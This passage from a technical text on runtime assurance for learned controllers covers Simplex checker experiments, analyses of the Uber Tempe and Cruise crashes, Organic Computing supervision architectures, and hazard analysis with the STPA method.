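In the first experiment, a motor turned a horizontal arm with a pole hinged at its end, and the controller had to keep the pole upright. The safe domain exchanged data every 4 ms with the network, which computed a motor voltage from the measured state. The monitor calculated an instability index every 2 ms from the angles and speeds of the arm and pole. The index is a quadratic function like the Lyapunov function V described earlier, and it is 0 when the pole is balanced and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable region.

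The fallback, a simple linear controller, takes over when the index reaches 1. The network regains control only when the index falls below 0.1. The monitor also checks whether the network's latest output is recent enough, so the fallback can take over if Linux misses a deadline.

In one run, the researchers pushed the pole, and the network drove it towards instability. The monitor switched to the fallback, which brought the pole back near balance, and the network then resumed control. The table gives the shortest and longest times in 10,000 measurements.

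| Step | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the sensors | 0.8 µs | 2.4 µs |
| Reading the network's output | 1.7 µs | 3.2 µs |
| Calculating the index | 0.2 µs | 0.4 µs |
| Choosing the controller | 0.1 µs | 3.1 µs |
| Sending the state to the network | 1.7 µs | 3.7 µs |
| Complete round trip through the network | 289 µs | 3,976 µs |

The longest times for the first five steps add up to less than 13 µs. At 10 m/s, the example vehicle would travel about 0.1 mm in that time. Round-trip times through the network varied by a factor of almost 14, and the longest round trip finished only 24 µs before the 4 ms deadline. Since every measured answer arrived in time, the experiment does not show how well the switch works when the network is late.

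The monitor also tested the current state rather than the predicted next one, so a single bad command could take the pole beyond recovery, as Nesti and colleagues acknowledge. This never happened in their experiments, and they accepted the risk because computing time was limited and their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious. The example vehicle has no such margin because its recoverable region is exact.

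#### The rover

The second experiment used a small wheeled rover in a corridor about 2 m wide. A network steered it using distances in three directions from a lidar that scanned every 100 ms. The safe domain used the same distances to define three zones around obstacles. It limited the rover to 1.5 m/s in the outer zone and 1 m/s in the middle zone. In the inner zone it stopped the rover, and a person had to confirm before the network could drive again.

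To test the zones, the researchers made the controller drive the rover toward an obstacle at close to its top speed of 3 m/s, and the zones prevented a collision. When they then threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, the checker commanded a stop within one 100 ms lidar period. A message's round trip between the domains took 10 µs or less in more than 99% of 10,000 tests, so the hypervisor added almost nothing to this delay.

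In a simulated attack, the researchers doubled the network's commands, which raised the rover's maximum speed from 1 to 2 m/s. The rover weaved more, and the zones repeatedly limited its speed, but it reached the end of the corridor without an emergency stop. This test shows that the checker can limit bad commands, but it provides little evidence about whether the hypervisor would stop an attacker from breaking into the safe domain, because the attack used an input that the researchers had built into the network's software. Three of the seven researchers have ties to the company that makes the hypervisor.

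### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle, a Volvo SUV fitted with the group's own experimental driving system, was travelling at about 20 m/s (45 mph) at night, and the woman was crossing away from any crosswalk. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs what the system did.

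| Time before impact | Speed | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 19.8 m/s | Vehicle | No path |
| 5.2 s | 19.9 m/s | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | 20.0 m/s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | 20.0 m/s | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8–2.7 s | 20.0 m/s | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
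| 2.6 s | 19.9 m/s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | 19.9 m/s | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | 19.6 m/s | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane; system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 s | 19.3 m/s | Bicycle | In the SUV's path; system suppresses braking |
| 0.2 s | 18.1 m/s | Bicycle | In the SUV's path; system sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 s | 17.4 m/s | – | Operator takes the steering wheel |

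The SUV lost some speed before the impact because it was approaching a planned right turn.

The system detected the pedestrian early enough to stop. It could brake at no more than 7 m/s², and its limit on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, was 5 m/s³, so it took 1.4 s to reach full permitted braking. Within these limits, the SUV needed about 42 m to stop, so it had to start braking no later than about 2.2 s before the impact. Radar had first detected the pedestrian 3.4 s before that deadline.

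The system failed to use this time because it discarded an object's previous positions whenever it changed the classification, which left it with a position but no velocity. It treated unknown objects as stationary and usually assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would move along that lane. It never classified the woman as a pedestrian, and even if it had, it would not have assumed that she intended to cross, because she was away from a crosswalk. An observer that kept its estimate of her motion when the classification changed could have shown her moving steadily towards the SUV's lane.

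#### One second without braking

The SUV was about 22 m from the point of impact when the system recognised the emergency. Stopping in that distance would have required a constant deceleration of about 8.4 m/s². Police tests showed that the SUV could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, but the system limited braking to 7 m/s².

In such an emergency, the system suppressed braking for one second. During this time it was supposed to verify the hazard and look for another path, or the operator was supposed to take over. Uber had added the delay because it feared false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The SUV covered almost 19 m in that second.

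After that second, the system still could not avoid the collision within its limits. Its designers had not allowed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe. By contrast, the Simplex checkers described earlier keep applying the fallback even when the vehicle is outside the recoverable region.

Without the suppression but with the same jerk limit, the system would have started braking 1.2 s before the impact, and the SUV would still have hit the pedestrian at roughly 14 or 15 m/s. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 10 m/s. These estimates do not account for the response time of the brakes or the possibility that the pedestrian would have moved clear.

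Uber later removed the suppression and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash. It reported no increase in false alarms, but was then testing at no more than 11 m/s (25 mph). It also changed the system to keep an object's previous positions and to account for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the pedestrian 88 m away, started braking more than 4 s before the original time of impact and avoided the collision.

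#### Two systems and one set of brakes

The Volvo also had a factory-fitted system that could brake automatically for pedestrians. Uber's design switched it off whenever the experimental system was driving. According to the NTSB, both companies considered the systems incompatible because the two radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brake module had no rule for deciding which braking command to follow if both systems sent one.

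Volvo simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 s before the impact and started braking 1.4 s before. In 17 variations, the SUV slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 4.5 m/s (10 mph).

The simulation assumed ideal sensors. Also, Volvo's pedestrian braking was specified for speeds up to 43 mph, and the SUV was travelling slightly faster than that when the braking would have started. However, a closed-course test by the British organisation Thatcham Research supports the result. At the speed of the Tempe crash, a standard Volvo of the same model either avoided a dummy with a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

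After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its radars and worked with Volvo on a priority rule for emergency braking, so that Uber's system and Volvo's factory system could run together. The arbitration problem was therefore solvable, and switching off the factory system had removed a working layer of protection.

#### The human as the last layer

Uber's design relied on the operator to act in an emergency. She was streaming a television show on her phone and spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards it. She looked down again 6 s before the impact and up about 1 s before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 s to detect the pedestrian and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

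The system did not alert the operator when the suppression began. It alerted her 0.2 s before the impact, and she braked 0.9 s after the alert. Earlier in the trip, she had needed 3 s to take control when the system warned her that it was disengaging. At 10 m/s, the example vehicle would travel 30 m during a 3 s human response.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety management as a contributing cause. It pointed to research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation and get worse as it fails less often. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one. Supervisors rarely reviewed the video recordings of the operator. Anyone whose safety argument relies on a human override therefore needs evidence of how often the person is watching and how quickly they respond.

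### The Cruise collision

In Tempe, the override came too late. In a collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors company, had already stopped when its fallback caused further injury.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes a crash in which a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into a robotaxi's path. The robotaxi steered right and braked hard but still hit her. After it stopped, its collision detection subsystem had to choose between staying where it was and pulling over out of traffic, based on the other road users involved, the point of impact and the estimated severity. The subsystem wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the robotaxi tried to pull over and dragged the woman forward.

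Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate the technical causes. As Axios reported in *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Exponent found that the robotaxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car before the impact. Its representation of the situation became wrong only around the moment of contact. The Autopian's *Internal report shows Cruise didn't think its robotaxi dragging a pedestrian was a big enough deal to fix the cars* quotes Exponent's explanation that just before the impact, the lidar sensors used for collision detection had only the pedestrian's raised leg in view.

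Carrier Management (2024) lists three errors from Exponent's analysis: the robotaxi failed to detect where the woman was, and it misjudged both which part of the car had hit her and its own position. It dragged her about 6 m. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the car reached 3.4 m/s (7.7 mph) and did not recognise that it was already in the lane next to the kerb. It would have had less reason to move if it had estimated its own position correctly.

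During the pullover, the system detected uneven wheel speeds because one wheel was spinning against the woman's leg. A checker could use such a signal to stop the vehicle even without identifying the cause.

These findings come from an investigation that Cruise commissioned. Smith (2024) cautions that the published version is heavily redacted and that Exponent is known for working with defendants. However, Cruise also acknowledged the misclassification and the unsuitable pullover in its recall report.

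#### A fallback needs a correct picture

For the example vehicle, full braking is a safe fallback if the gap and speed lie in the recoverable region. Pulling over also requires knowing which lane the vehicle is in, whether the path to the kerb is clear, and whether anyone is touching the vehicle or lying under it. If the state estimate leaves out the last item, pulling over can look safe when it is not. Pulling over also relies heavily on perception, which may have just failed.

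Stopping isn't always safe. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated Cruise vehicles for unnecessary hard braking and for becoming immobilised, and noted that both can increase the risk of a crash. A stationary vehicle may block traffic or be in the path of another car.

Whether the vehicle should pull over or stop in its lane depends on how likely its movement is to endanger someone. Suppose engineers judge that dragging a person is 1,000 times as harmful as blocking the lane. Pulling over is then better only if the probability that someone is under or against the vehicle is below 0.1%. After a collision with a pedestrian it was tracking moments earlier, the system should assume a much higher probability.

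Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur because of this fault once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The recall covered 950 driving systems. If 950 vehicles each drove 50,000 miles a year, that rate would mean anywhere from one such collision every two years to about five a year. Engineers can hardly rely on test driving to find faults this rare. Cruise issued a software update that, it said, would have kept the robotaxi still.

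Koopman (2024), in his analysis of the crash, points out that the robotaxi began to pull over almost at once, without waiting for remote staff. He also warns that a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for the state a vehicle should reach after a failure, does not guarantee minimal risk. Waiting for a second opinion would have been much less risky here than in Tempe, because the robotaxi was already stationary.

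### Returning control

After an override, the checker needs a rule for when to return control to the learned component. The pendulum's checker uses different thresholds for taking control away and giving it back. This hysteresis avoids chattering, the rapid switching of control back and forth.

For the example vehicle, the second threshold can be set on the stopping distance divided by the gap, v²/(10d), because this ratio falls as the vehicle slows. The reserve d − v²/10 is unsuitable because it stays constant under full braking and would never reach a higher release value.

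Suppose the learned controller keeps proposing to accelerate at 2 m/s², and the fallback takes over at 10 m/s with a gap of 11 m. If the checker releases control once the ratio is below 0.5, the fallback brakes for 1.4 s, slowing the vehicle to 3 m/s and leaving a gap of 1.9 m. With a release threshold of 0.1, it brakes for 1.8 s, slowing the vehicle to 1 m/s and leaving a gap of 1.1 m.

If the learned controller then still proposes to accelerate, the checker has to intervene again after 0.2 s in the first case and 0.4 s in the second. Hysteresis makes switching less frequent but does not fix the learned controller. A low ratio shows only that the vehicle has room to stop.

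This was less of a problem for the pendulum, because an external push started the trouble and the network worked well near the balanced position. If a camera network fails because of a shadow, the shadow may still be there after the vehicle slows down. In that case, the release condition should include evidence that the cause has gone, such as normal readings from the input monitor in Cofer's taxiing design. Engineers can also limit how many times control may return to the network before the vehicle has to stay stopped.

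Nesti and colleagues also mention switching by blending, which shifts control gradually from one controller to the other. An equal mixture of full braking at 5 m/s² and acceleration at 2 m/s² gives braking at only 1.5 m/s², so the checker has to test the blended command as well.

The rover's rule is stricter because a person must confirm before it moves again. This prevents repeated switching, but the vehicle may have to wait for a response, and on a public road it may block traffic. The person also needs enough information to decide. Engineers could apply a similar rule after any collision and treat moving off, even to pull over, as a return of control. For the Cruise robotaxi, the release condition would have had to include a check that nobody was under the vehicle.

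## Supervising a component that keeps learning

The containment argument doesn't depend on how the learned controller behaves, so developers can retrain it during operation without invalidating the proof. But retraining changes how often the fallback has to act, and no real fallback works every time. Suppose full braking fails to prevent a collision in one of every 10,000 takeovers, perhaps because of ice or worn brakes. If the learned controller causes one takeover per 1,000 km, such a failure occurs once in 10 million km. If a retrained version causes one every 10 km, it occurs once in 100,000 km, even though the checker and the fallback haven't changed.

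Retraining a perception network can invalidate the safety proof, because the checker may rely on the network's output. An error bound that engineers measured with the old weights does not apply to the new ones, and a monitor that compares activation patterns with stored ones needs a new set of stored patterns. The proof therefore still holds after retraining only if the checker tests the component's output without assuming that it is correct.

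### The layers of Organic Computing

Researchers in Organic Computing planned for continued learning from the start. They expected technical systems to consist of so many interacting parts that designers could not specify a response to every situation. Richter, Mnif and colleagues (2006), in *Towards a generic observer/controller architecture for organic computing*, proposed an architecture that lets the parts organise themselves but can intervene when their combined behaviour becomes undesirable. Prothmann (2011), in *Organic Traffic Control*, describes its components and applies them to traffic lights:

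- **Productive system.** This does the actual work, such as switching the lights. The layers above it can change its settings.
- **Observer.** It samples data from the productive system, stores and smooths them, and calculates indicators for the whole system. It may also predict how these will develop. It then combines the results into a short list of numbers that describes the situation.
- **Controller, first level.** This holds a set of rules. Each rule links a range of situations to an action and records how well the action has worked. The controller applies a matching rule, measures the result and updates the record.
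- **Controller, second level.** When no rule fits, an optimisation algorithm searches for a new one and tries the candidates in a simulation before the first level may use them.

People set the goal that both levels of the controller pursue. In the later multi-layer form, layer 0 is the productive system, layers 1 and 2 contain the controller's two levels, and layer 3 is the interface for human goals and for exchanging data with neighbouring systems. Gill (2018) notes in *Comparison of Self-Aware and Organic Computing Systems* that layer 0 keeps running if the upper layers fail.

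In Organic Computing, the "observer" combines state estimation with monitoring, and the "controller" usually adjusts settings instead of driving actuators. Together they form a supervisor that itself learns, whereas in Simplex a simple checker supervises a learned controller. The system below the learning supervisor may be a conventional program, whose built-in limits then have to contain the supervisor's mistakes.

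*Controlled Self-Organisation Using Learning Classifier Systems* (Richter, 2009) tested the architecture on simulated chickens in a cage. The observer measured how closely the birds clustered, the controller intervened with noise, and the number of birds killed was a measure of success. Traffic lights are a more practical application. *Self-Adaptive Systems in Organic Computing* (Niederquell, 2018) compared four approaches to self-improving systems and found all but the traffic-light approach rather theoretical.

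### One cycle at a junction

At a simplified junction, a main road crosses a side road, and each has one lane to control. The current signal plan repeats every 75 s. The main road has a green light for 40 s and the side road for 25 s, and the changes between them take the remaining 10 s.

The observer counts the vehicles that passed during the last ten cycles, or 750 s. If 125 passed on the main road and 50 on the side road, the flows are 600 and 240 vehicles an hour. The observer also estimates the average delay, weighted by flow. If drivers wait 20 s on the main road and 35 s on the side road, the average is (600 × 20 + 240 × 35)/840 = 24.3 s. Prothmann left out prediction to keep the observer simple.

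The first level of the controller looks for rules that cover this pair of flows. Suppose two matching rules specify plan A, with predicted delays of 24 s and 30 s, and a third specifies plan B, with 28 s. The controller weights each prediction by the rule's fitness, which measures how accurate its predictions have been. If the two rules for plan A have fitness values of 0.8 and 0.4, their weighted average is 26 s, so the controller chooses plan A.

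After running the plan for a set number of cycles, the controller compares the measured delay with the predictions. If the delay is 32 s and each prediction moves a fifth of the way towards that value, the average for plan A rises to 27.2 s. A second delay of 32 s raises the average to 28.2 s if the fitness values stay the same, and the controller then selects plan B.

If the main road's flow rises to 900 vehicles an hour, there may be no matching rule. The second level can take several minutes to find one. In the meantime, the first level looks for the rule created for the most similar traffic and checks that its signal plan has enough capacity. If so, it copies the rule and widens its range to cover the new flows. The current plan gives the main road 40 s of green in every 75 s. If a lane can discharge 1,800 vehicles an hour during continuous green, this plan can handle 960, so it passes.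 If no plan passes, the controller uses a default.

The second level uses an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly combines and randomly changes signal plans and keeps those with the shortest delays. It estimates the delays with a traffic simulator or, for lights with fixed timings, with a standard formula. Each plan consists of numbers between 0 and 1, and the way the algorithm converts them into times rules out forbidden plans. For the simplified junction, suppose each road must have at least 10 s of green. With 10 s for the changes, the shortest possible cycle is 30 s, and the longest Prothmann allows is 120 s. The numbers 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3 then mean:

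- The cycle lasts 30 + 0.5 × 90 = 75 s.
- After the minimum green times and the changes, 75 − 20 − 10 = 45 s remain to be shared.
- The main road gets two thirds of this and the side road one third, because 0.6 is twice 0.3. Their green times are 10 + 30 = 40 s and 10 + 15 = 25 s.

No combination of numbers can shorten the signal changes or give a road less than 10 s of green. The best plan becomes a new rule, which also covers slightly different traffic flows.

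#### Results in simulation

Prothmann tested the system on simulations of two junctions in Hamburg, K7 with three arms and K3 with four. The tests used typical workday traffic, with ten runs each. The table shows how much the system reduced the average delay compared with the signal plans in use at the junctions, and how many searches for new rules it made.

| Junction, method of estimating delay | Reduction, day 1 | Reduction, day 3 | Searches, day 1 | Searches, day 3 |
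|---|---|---|---|---|
| K7, formula | 13.7% | 14.9% | 85 | 38 |
| K7, simulator | 15.4% | 16.6% | 131 | 29 |
| K3, formula | 20.9% | 21.2% | 99 | 59 |
| K3, simulator | 20.8% | 23.2% | 145 | 33 |

Most of the improvement was already there on the first day. Remembering rules mainly reduced the number of searches, by about 40% to 80%.

At K3, the system did slightly worse than the existing plans at the start of the morning peak, because the observer's average lagged behind the rising traffic. In the simplified junction, the ten cycles it averages over last 12.5 minutes, so if the flow rises by 20 vehicles an hour every minute, the average is about 125 vehicles an hour too low.

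The results assume better vehicle detectors than the junctions had. The AIMSUN simulator stood in for the real junction, and in two of the four tests the second level also used it to develop the rules. Prothmann mentions this overlap as a possible reason why the simulator did slightly better than the formula at K7, but considers the larger number of searches a more likely one. The overlap cannot explain the whole improvement, because the formula also reduced delays substantially.

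### The limits of testing rules in simulation

Prothmann describes simulation as a safe way to evaluate new actions, since a bad action does no harm during the test. According to Gill, safety requires layer 1 to use only existing rules, because an untested solution would be unacceptable. But unless the simulator represents the relevant hazards correctly, a simulated test doesn't show that a rule is safe.

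In the obstacle example, a simulator set for dry-road braking would pass a rule that starts full braking at a gap of 10.5 m when the vehicle travels at 10 m/s. On the wet road, where braking is half as strong, a vehicle following this rule would hit the obstacle at 6.9 m/s. The first level would lower its rating of the rule only after the collision. Learning from measured results is suitable when the harm is delay, because a bad signal plan delays drivers somewhat and the controller can choose a better one next time.

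Even with a perfect simulator, testing covers only a sample of situations. If a rule passes all of 300 randomly chosen runs, engineers can be 95% confident only that it fails in less than 1% of such situations. The first level also applies widened rules to traffic they have not been simulated in. The capacity check limits congestion but does not test safety.

The traffic lights stay safe because of preset limits. Sommer's *Towards a decentralized intelligent traffic management system* describes phases between green lights when all lights are red to prevent accidents. As long as the learning layers cannot shorten these phases, even their worst plan causes only delays. Prothmann also kept the order of the phases fixed. He suggests that a later version could change the order using a preset table of clearance times and a consistency check, but thinks it is probably infeasible to let an algorithm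 rewrite the lights' control program during operation. Sommer lists mechanisms for ensuring correct behaviour as future work.

Fixed limits on settings are not enough to keep the vehicle safe, because whether a command is safe depends on the vehicle's state. Accelerating at 2 m/s² is harmless 50 m from the obstacle but leads to a collision if the vehicle is 10.5 m away and moving at 10 m/s. The Organic Computing architecture defines no recoverable region to check commands against. Engineers could add a Simplex checker between layers 1 and 0, so that the learning layers could safely propose any rule.

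*A Two-Layered Management Architecture for Building Adaptive Real-Time Systems* (Kluge, Uhrig and colleagues, 2008) raises a related objection for computers that must never miss a deadline. An evolving rule set can contain bad rules until learning removes them, and in such systems bad rules must not occur. The paper's lower layer therefore uses small, fixed rule sets that reach a decision within a known time. For example, it can give a program more processing time if the program is about to miss its deadline. A global manager handles problems that require information from several modules, such as moving a program to another processor.

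### Supervising many components

When a system has many agents, engineers also have to choose between one supervisor for all of them and one for each. *Creating Collaboration Patterns in Multi-Agent Systems with Generic Observer/Controller Architectures* (Cakar, Hähner and Müller-Schloer, 2008) compares the two arrangements at a simulated junction without traffic lights. Each car's basic program avoided collisions, but without supervision, cars from the two roads blocked each other in the middle. With one supervisor per car, each car gave way to neighbours that had waited longer. The central supervisor instead added up the waiting times on each road and let the road with the larger total go first. Cakar and colleagues expected the central design to do better when there were few conflicts and the distributed one to do better in more complex situations.

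A supervisor may also lack permission to see the data it needs. Frost and Nieße (2026), in *Architectures for Robust Self-Organizing Energy Systems under Information and Control Constraints*, simulated a neighbourhood where software agents managed wind turbines, solar panels, batteries and households. The agents exchanged messages to match the neighbourhood's power to the best level of self-consumption. One compromised agent attacked the system by sending false power values.

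#### What the observer needs to see

In earlier work, which they summarise, Frost and Nieße compared four types of observer. One used data from the whole network, one watched a single component, and two watched groups of components. They gave each type increasing amounts of information:

1. The sender and time of each message
2. Message delays and network traffic as well
3. The values in the messages as well
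4. The technical limits of the device concerned as well

No observer detected attacks reliably with only the first two levels of information. Detection became satisfactory once the observer could read the messages. The observer for a single component did best, probably because it concentrated on one agent's behaviour. Grouping components did not help. This helps privacy, because the most effective observer can keep its data local. Frost and Nieße propose adding a central observer that watches traffic across the network but does not read the messages.

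#### Central and distributed responses

The 2026 experiments assumed such a two-level observer and tested how a controller should respond. The attack began at time step 20, and the controller became active at step 36. The central controller sent every agent a new communication plan that left out the compromised agent. The decentralised controller stopped communicating with that agent and warned its neighbours, which passed the warning on.

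| Measure | Attack, no response | Central controller | Decentralised controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution quality | Outside normal range | Back in normal range | Back in normal range |
| Duration of optimisation | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| Messages exchanged | Normal | Normal | Occasional peaks above normal range |

Each controller repaired the result, so the choice between them may depend on how much communication the network can handle and who is allowed to control which devices. A central controller can also assign the excluded agent's task to another agent, whereas a decentralised one may not have enough information about the other agents to do this. Frost and Nieße described a hierarchical controller that combines the two, but did not test it.

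The experiments cover one type of attack in one neighbourhood, and the result was distorted for 16 time steps before the controller acted. They also do not show how the observer would treat an agent whose behaviour changes because its owner has retrained it. If the observer learned its model of normal behaviour from old data, it may flag an improved agent as compromised. Engineers could update that model after each retraining, but an attacker could exploit careless updates to make false data look normal.

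### Retraining after a takeover

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) adds retraining to the original Simplex design, along with a rule for returning control to the learned controller. While the fallback is in control, an adaptation module retrains the learned controller's network to improve it, and the network can later take over again.

In the obstacle example, the vehicle might be travelling at 10 m/s with a gap of 11.2 m when the network proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s². After 0.1 s, the gap would be 10.19 m and the stopping distance 10.40 m, so the logic rejects the command and the fallback applies the brakes. The adaptation module stores the state and the rejected command with a penalty.

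One check later, the vehicle is travelling at 9.5 m/s and the gap is 10.23 m. The module can calculate the command the network would give now without executing it. Accelerating again would leave a gap of 9.27 m but a stopping distance of 9.41 m, so that command earns another penalty. Holding the speed would leave a gap of 9.28 m and a stopping distance of only 9.03 m, so that command is recoverable and earns a reward. *Neural Simplex Architecture* recommends this kind of reinforcement learning over training on correct examples. Its reward also takes performance into account, because a network that always proposed full braking would never need a takeover but would keep the vehicle from going anywhere.

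*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) describes a later design that can collect training examples in two ways. In shadow mode, the module calculates the network's proposal at every step and simulates its effect, as above. In off-policy retraining, it records the fallback's actual command and the result. The paper presents the off-policy method as preferable, and this method needs no simulation or model of the plant. However, its examples show how well braking works but not what the network's own proposals would have done.

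The later design also keeps the examples from the network's original training and gradually replaces them with new ones. This makes retraining more stable and lets it start almost immediately, but it can slow learning. In the obstacle example, the fallback stops the vehicle in 2 s, which gives about 20 new examples. If the original collection contains 100,000, the new ones make up only 0.02% of it, so the network may repeat its mistake many times before it learns to avoid it.

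Retraining can also give the controller and the checker the same fault. If the penalties come from the checker's verdicts, the network learns to satisfy the checker, even where the checker is wrong. On a wet road, a checker set for dry-road braking accepts commands that lead to a collision, and the adaptation module rewards the network for proposing them. The number of takeovers then falls without the vehicle becoming safer. Engineers therefore need an independent measure of success, such as measured distance to obstacles or measured braking force.

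A rise in takeovers is easier to interpret. If the old version caused two a day on average and the new one causes eight on its first day, chance alone would produce eight or more only about once in 900 days. Engineers can then restore the old version while they look for the cause.

### Agents that come to depend on the filter

Developers can also switch on a safety filter while they train a controller by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. The filter prevents damage during training, but it can hide the consequences of mistakes. If the agent earns a reward for every metre the vehicle advances and nothing for avoiding the filter's interventions, it can propose full acceleration all the time. The filter brakes before the obstacle, so the agent has no reason to learn to brake. Without the filter, a vehicle that follows such an agent and starts 20 m from the obstacle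 at 10 m/s would hit it at 13.4 m/s.

A dependent agent is also more vulnerable while the filter is working, because it keeps no safety margin of its own. Suppose the estimated gap is 2 m too long. An agent that brakes by itself at an estimated 20 m stops 8 m short of the obstacle. Another agent holds 10 m/s until a switching checker intervenes at an estimated 11 m. It is then 9 m from the obstacle and hits it at 3.2 m/s.

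Engineers can test whether agents depend on the filter by training some with it and some without it, then running both groups with and without it. Agents trained with the filter depend on it if they do well only when it is on. A single pair of agents proves little, because results vary with the random numbers used in training. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues therefore trained 880 agents and averaged the results for each combination over ten random seeds in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022).

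*Learning When to Act* (2026) describes an agent that chooses both a command and the time until the next one. Longer intervals reduce communication but delay corrections. The complete system also includes a runtime-assurance shield and a penalty for triggering it. An ablation removed both on three control tasks: a pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart and a quadrotor.

| Task | Average interval with shield and penalty | Average interval without them |
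|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.385 s | 0.266 s |
| Cart and pole | 0.308 s | 0.167 s |
| Quadrotor | 0.281 s | 0.222 s |

Without the shield and penalty, the system had to update its commands more often. One measure of deviation also roughly doubled for the cart and pole and tripled for the quadrotor. According to the paper, the shield both guides training and protects the system during operation, and the agent can exploit that protection. Relying on it may be acceptable if the shield always stays on, but doing so makes every error in the shield more serious.

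The penalty is a common remedy for dependence on the shield, because it gives the agent a reason to avoid interventions. This ablation removed the shield and the penalty together, so it cannot show how well the penalty works. Removing only the penalty would show whether agents trigger the shield more often, and switching off the shield after training would show what they had learned to do without it.

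*Learning When to Act* also tests a pendulum controller that learns only the command, with the interval fixed. The shield intervened in 80.6% of steps, and the system behaved like a conventional linear-quadratic regulator running at the shortest interval.

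## Harms that the checker's rules leave out

A robot arm picks up a bottle of solvent and sets it down beside a hot stove. The arm hits nothing and stays within its speed and force limits. A checker that enforces only those limits and collision avoidance accepts every command, even though the solvent may catch fire.

The fifth premise of the containment argument, that the rules checked cover the harms that matter, is false in this case. The induction proves that a system never leaves the states its rules permit. If nobody wrote a rule about keeping flammable liquids away from heat, the permitted states include one where a bottle of flammable liquid is beside the stove.

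### How hazard analysis produces the rules

Engineers derive safety rules from a hazard analysis. In systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), they first list the accidents they want to prevent, then the hazards that could lead to them, and turn each hazard into a safety constraint. Next they draw a diagram of who controls what and which feedback each controller receives. For every command in the diagram, they ask how it could be unsafe. For the arm, the answers might include:

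- **Given in the wrong context:** the arm releases the bottle beside a hot stove.
- **Not given when needed:** the arm keeps its grip when a person tries to take the bottle.
- **Given too early or too late:** the arm lets go before the bottle is standing on the counter.
- **Given for too long or too short a time:** the arm holds the bottle above the stove for a minute.

The engineers then look for causes, such as a stove that stays hot after someone switches it off, and write requirements to prevent them.

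*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) applies this hazard analysis method to a planned flight test. A neural network was to fly a wingman aircraft into formation with a piloted lead aircraft. A safety filter would correct the network's commands, a separate monitor would watch the aircraft's flight limits, and a safety pilot on board could take over at any time. The analysis found six hazards, which the design handles in different ways.

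| Hazard | Protection during the test |
|---|---|
| Too close to another aircraft or the ground | Filter for the lead aircraft, safety pilot for other traffic, minimum altitude for the ground |
| Loss of control | Flight-limit monitor, safety pilot |
| Leaving the permitted airspace | Filter |
| Manoeuvre too violent for the pilot or airframe | Flight-limit monitor |
| Loss of test data | Data recorder |
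| Planned operation not carried out | Crew and ground station |

The filter therefore enforces only the airspace boundary and separation from the lead aircraft. The analysis also covered unsafe behaviour by the filter itself, which might push the aircraft past its structural limits, intervene unnecessarily or produce no output. If the filter fails, the safety pilot has to take control.

Other unsafe actions involved information. The lead aircraft might send a wrong position or none at all, so both aircraft have to check that the reported values are plausible. During the flight, the crew might also input a new airspace boundary that the aircraft is already too close to, so the team added a check before the new boundary reaches the filter. This check protects the containment argument's starting condition, which a purely mathematical analysis of the filter would assume holds.

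The team classed four further rules as soft constraints, which are desirable but which the filter does not enforce:

- Within about 150 m of the lead aircraft, the wingman's nose should stay at least 15 m behind the lead's tail.
- Within the same distance, the wingman should fly no higher than the lead, so that the safety pilot can see it.
- Between 30 and 90 m, the wingman should approach at less than 3 m/s.
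- The wingman should stay 15 m away from the lead's path over the past minute, to avoid its jet wash.

The network learns these preferences during training, and the safety pilot watches for violations. Hobbs and colleagues require that the pilot know the filter does not protect against these violations. Crossing the jet wash quickly may be harmless, but staying in it can cause a loss of control, which is one of the six hazards. A rule against entering the jet wash would be stricter than necessary, but a more precise rule would have to account for how long the aircraft has been in it.

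The hazard list drew on earlier studies and interviews with people involved in the project, and the test plan excluded night flights, bad weather and hostile interference. Expert review can find missing hazards, but neither review nor calculation can prove that the hazard list is complete. Bloomfield and colleagues treat completeness as a claim that needs its own evidence. They collect "defeaters", reasons why a claim may be wrong, and suggest building a counter-case to refute it. They held two workshops where outside experts looked for defeaters in their templates.

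### Passing a stopped school bus

A collision checker can leave out even a well-known traffic rule. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo's robotaxis after one drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta without hitting anyone. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended while children were getting off. Waymo issued a software recall that December, after further cases in Austin, Texas.

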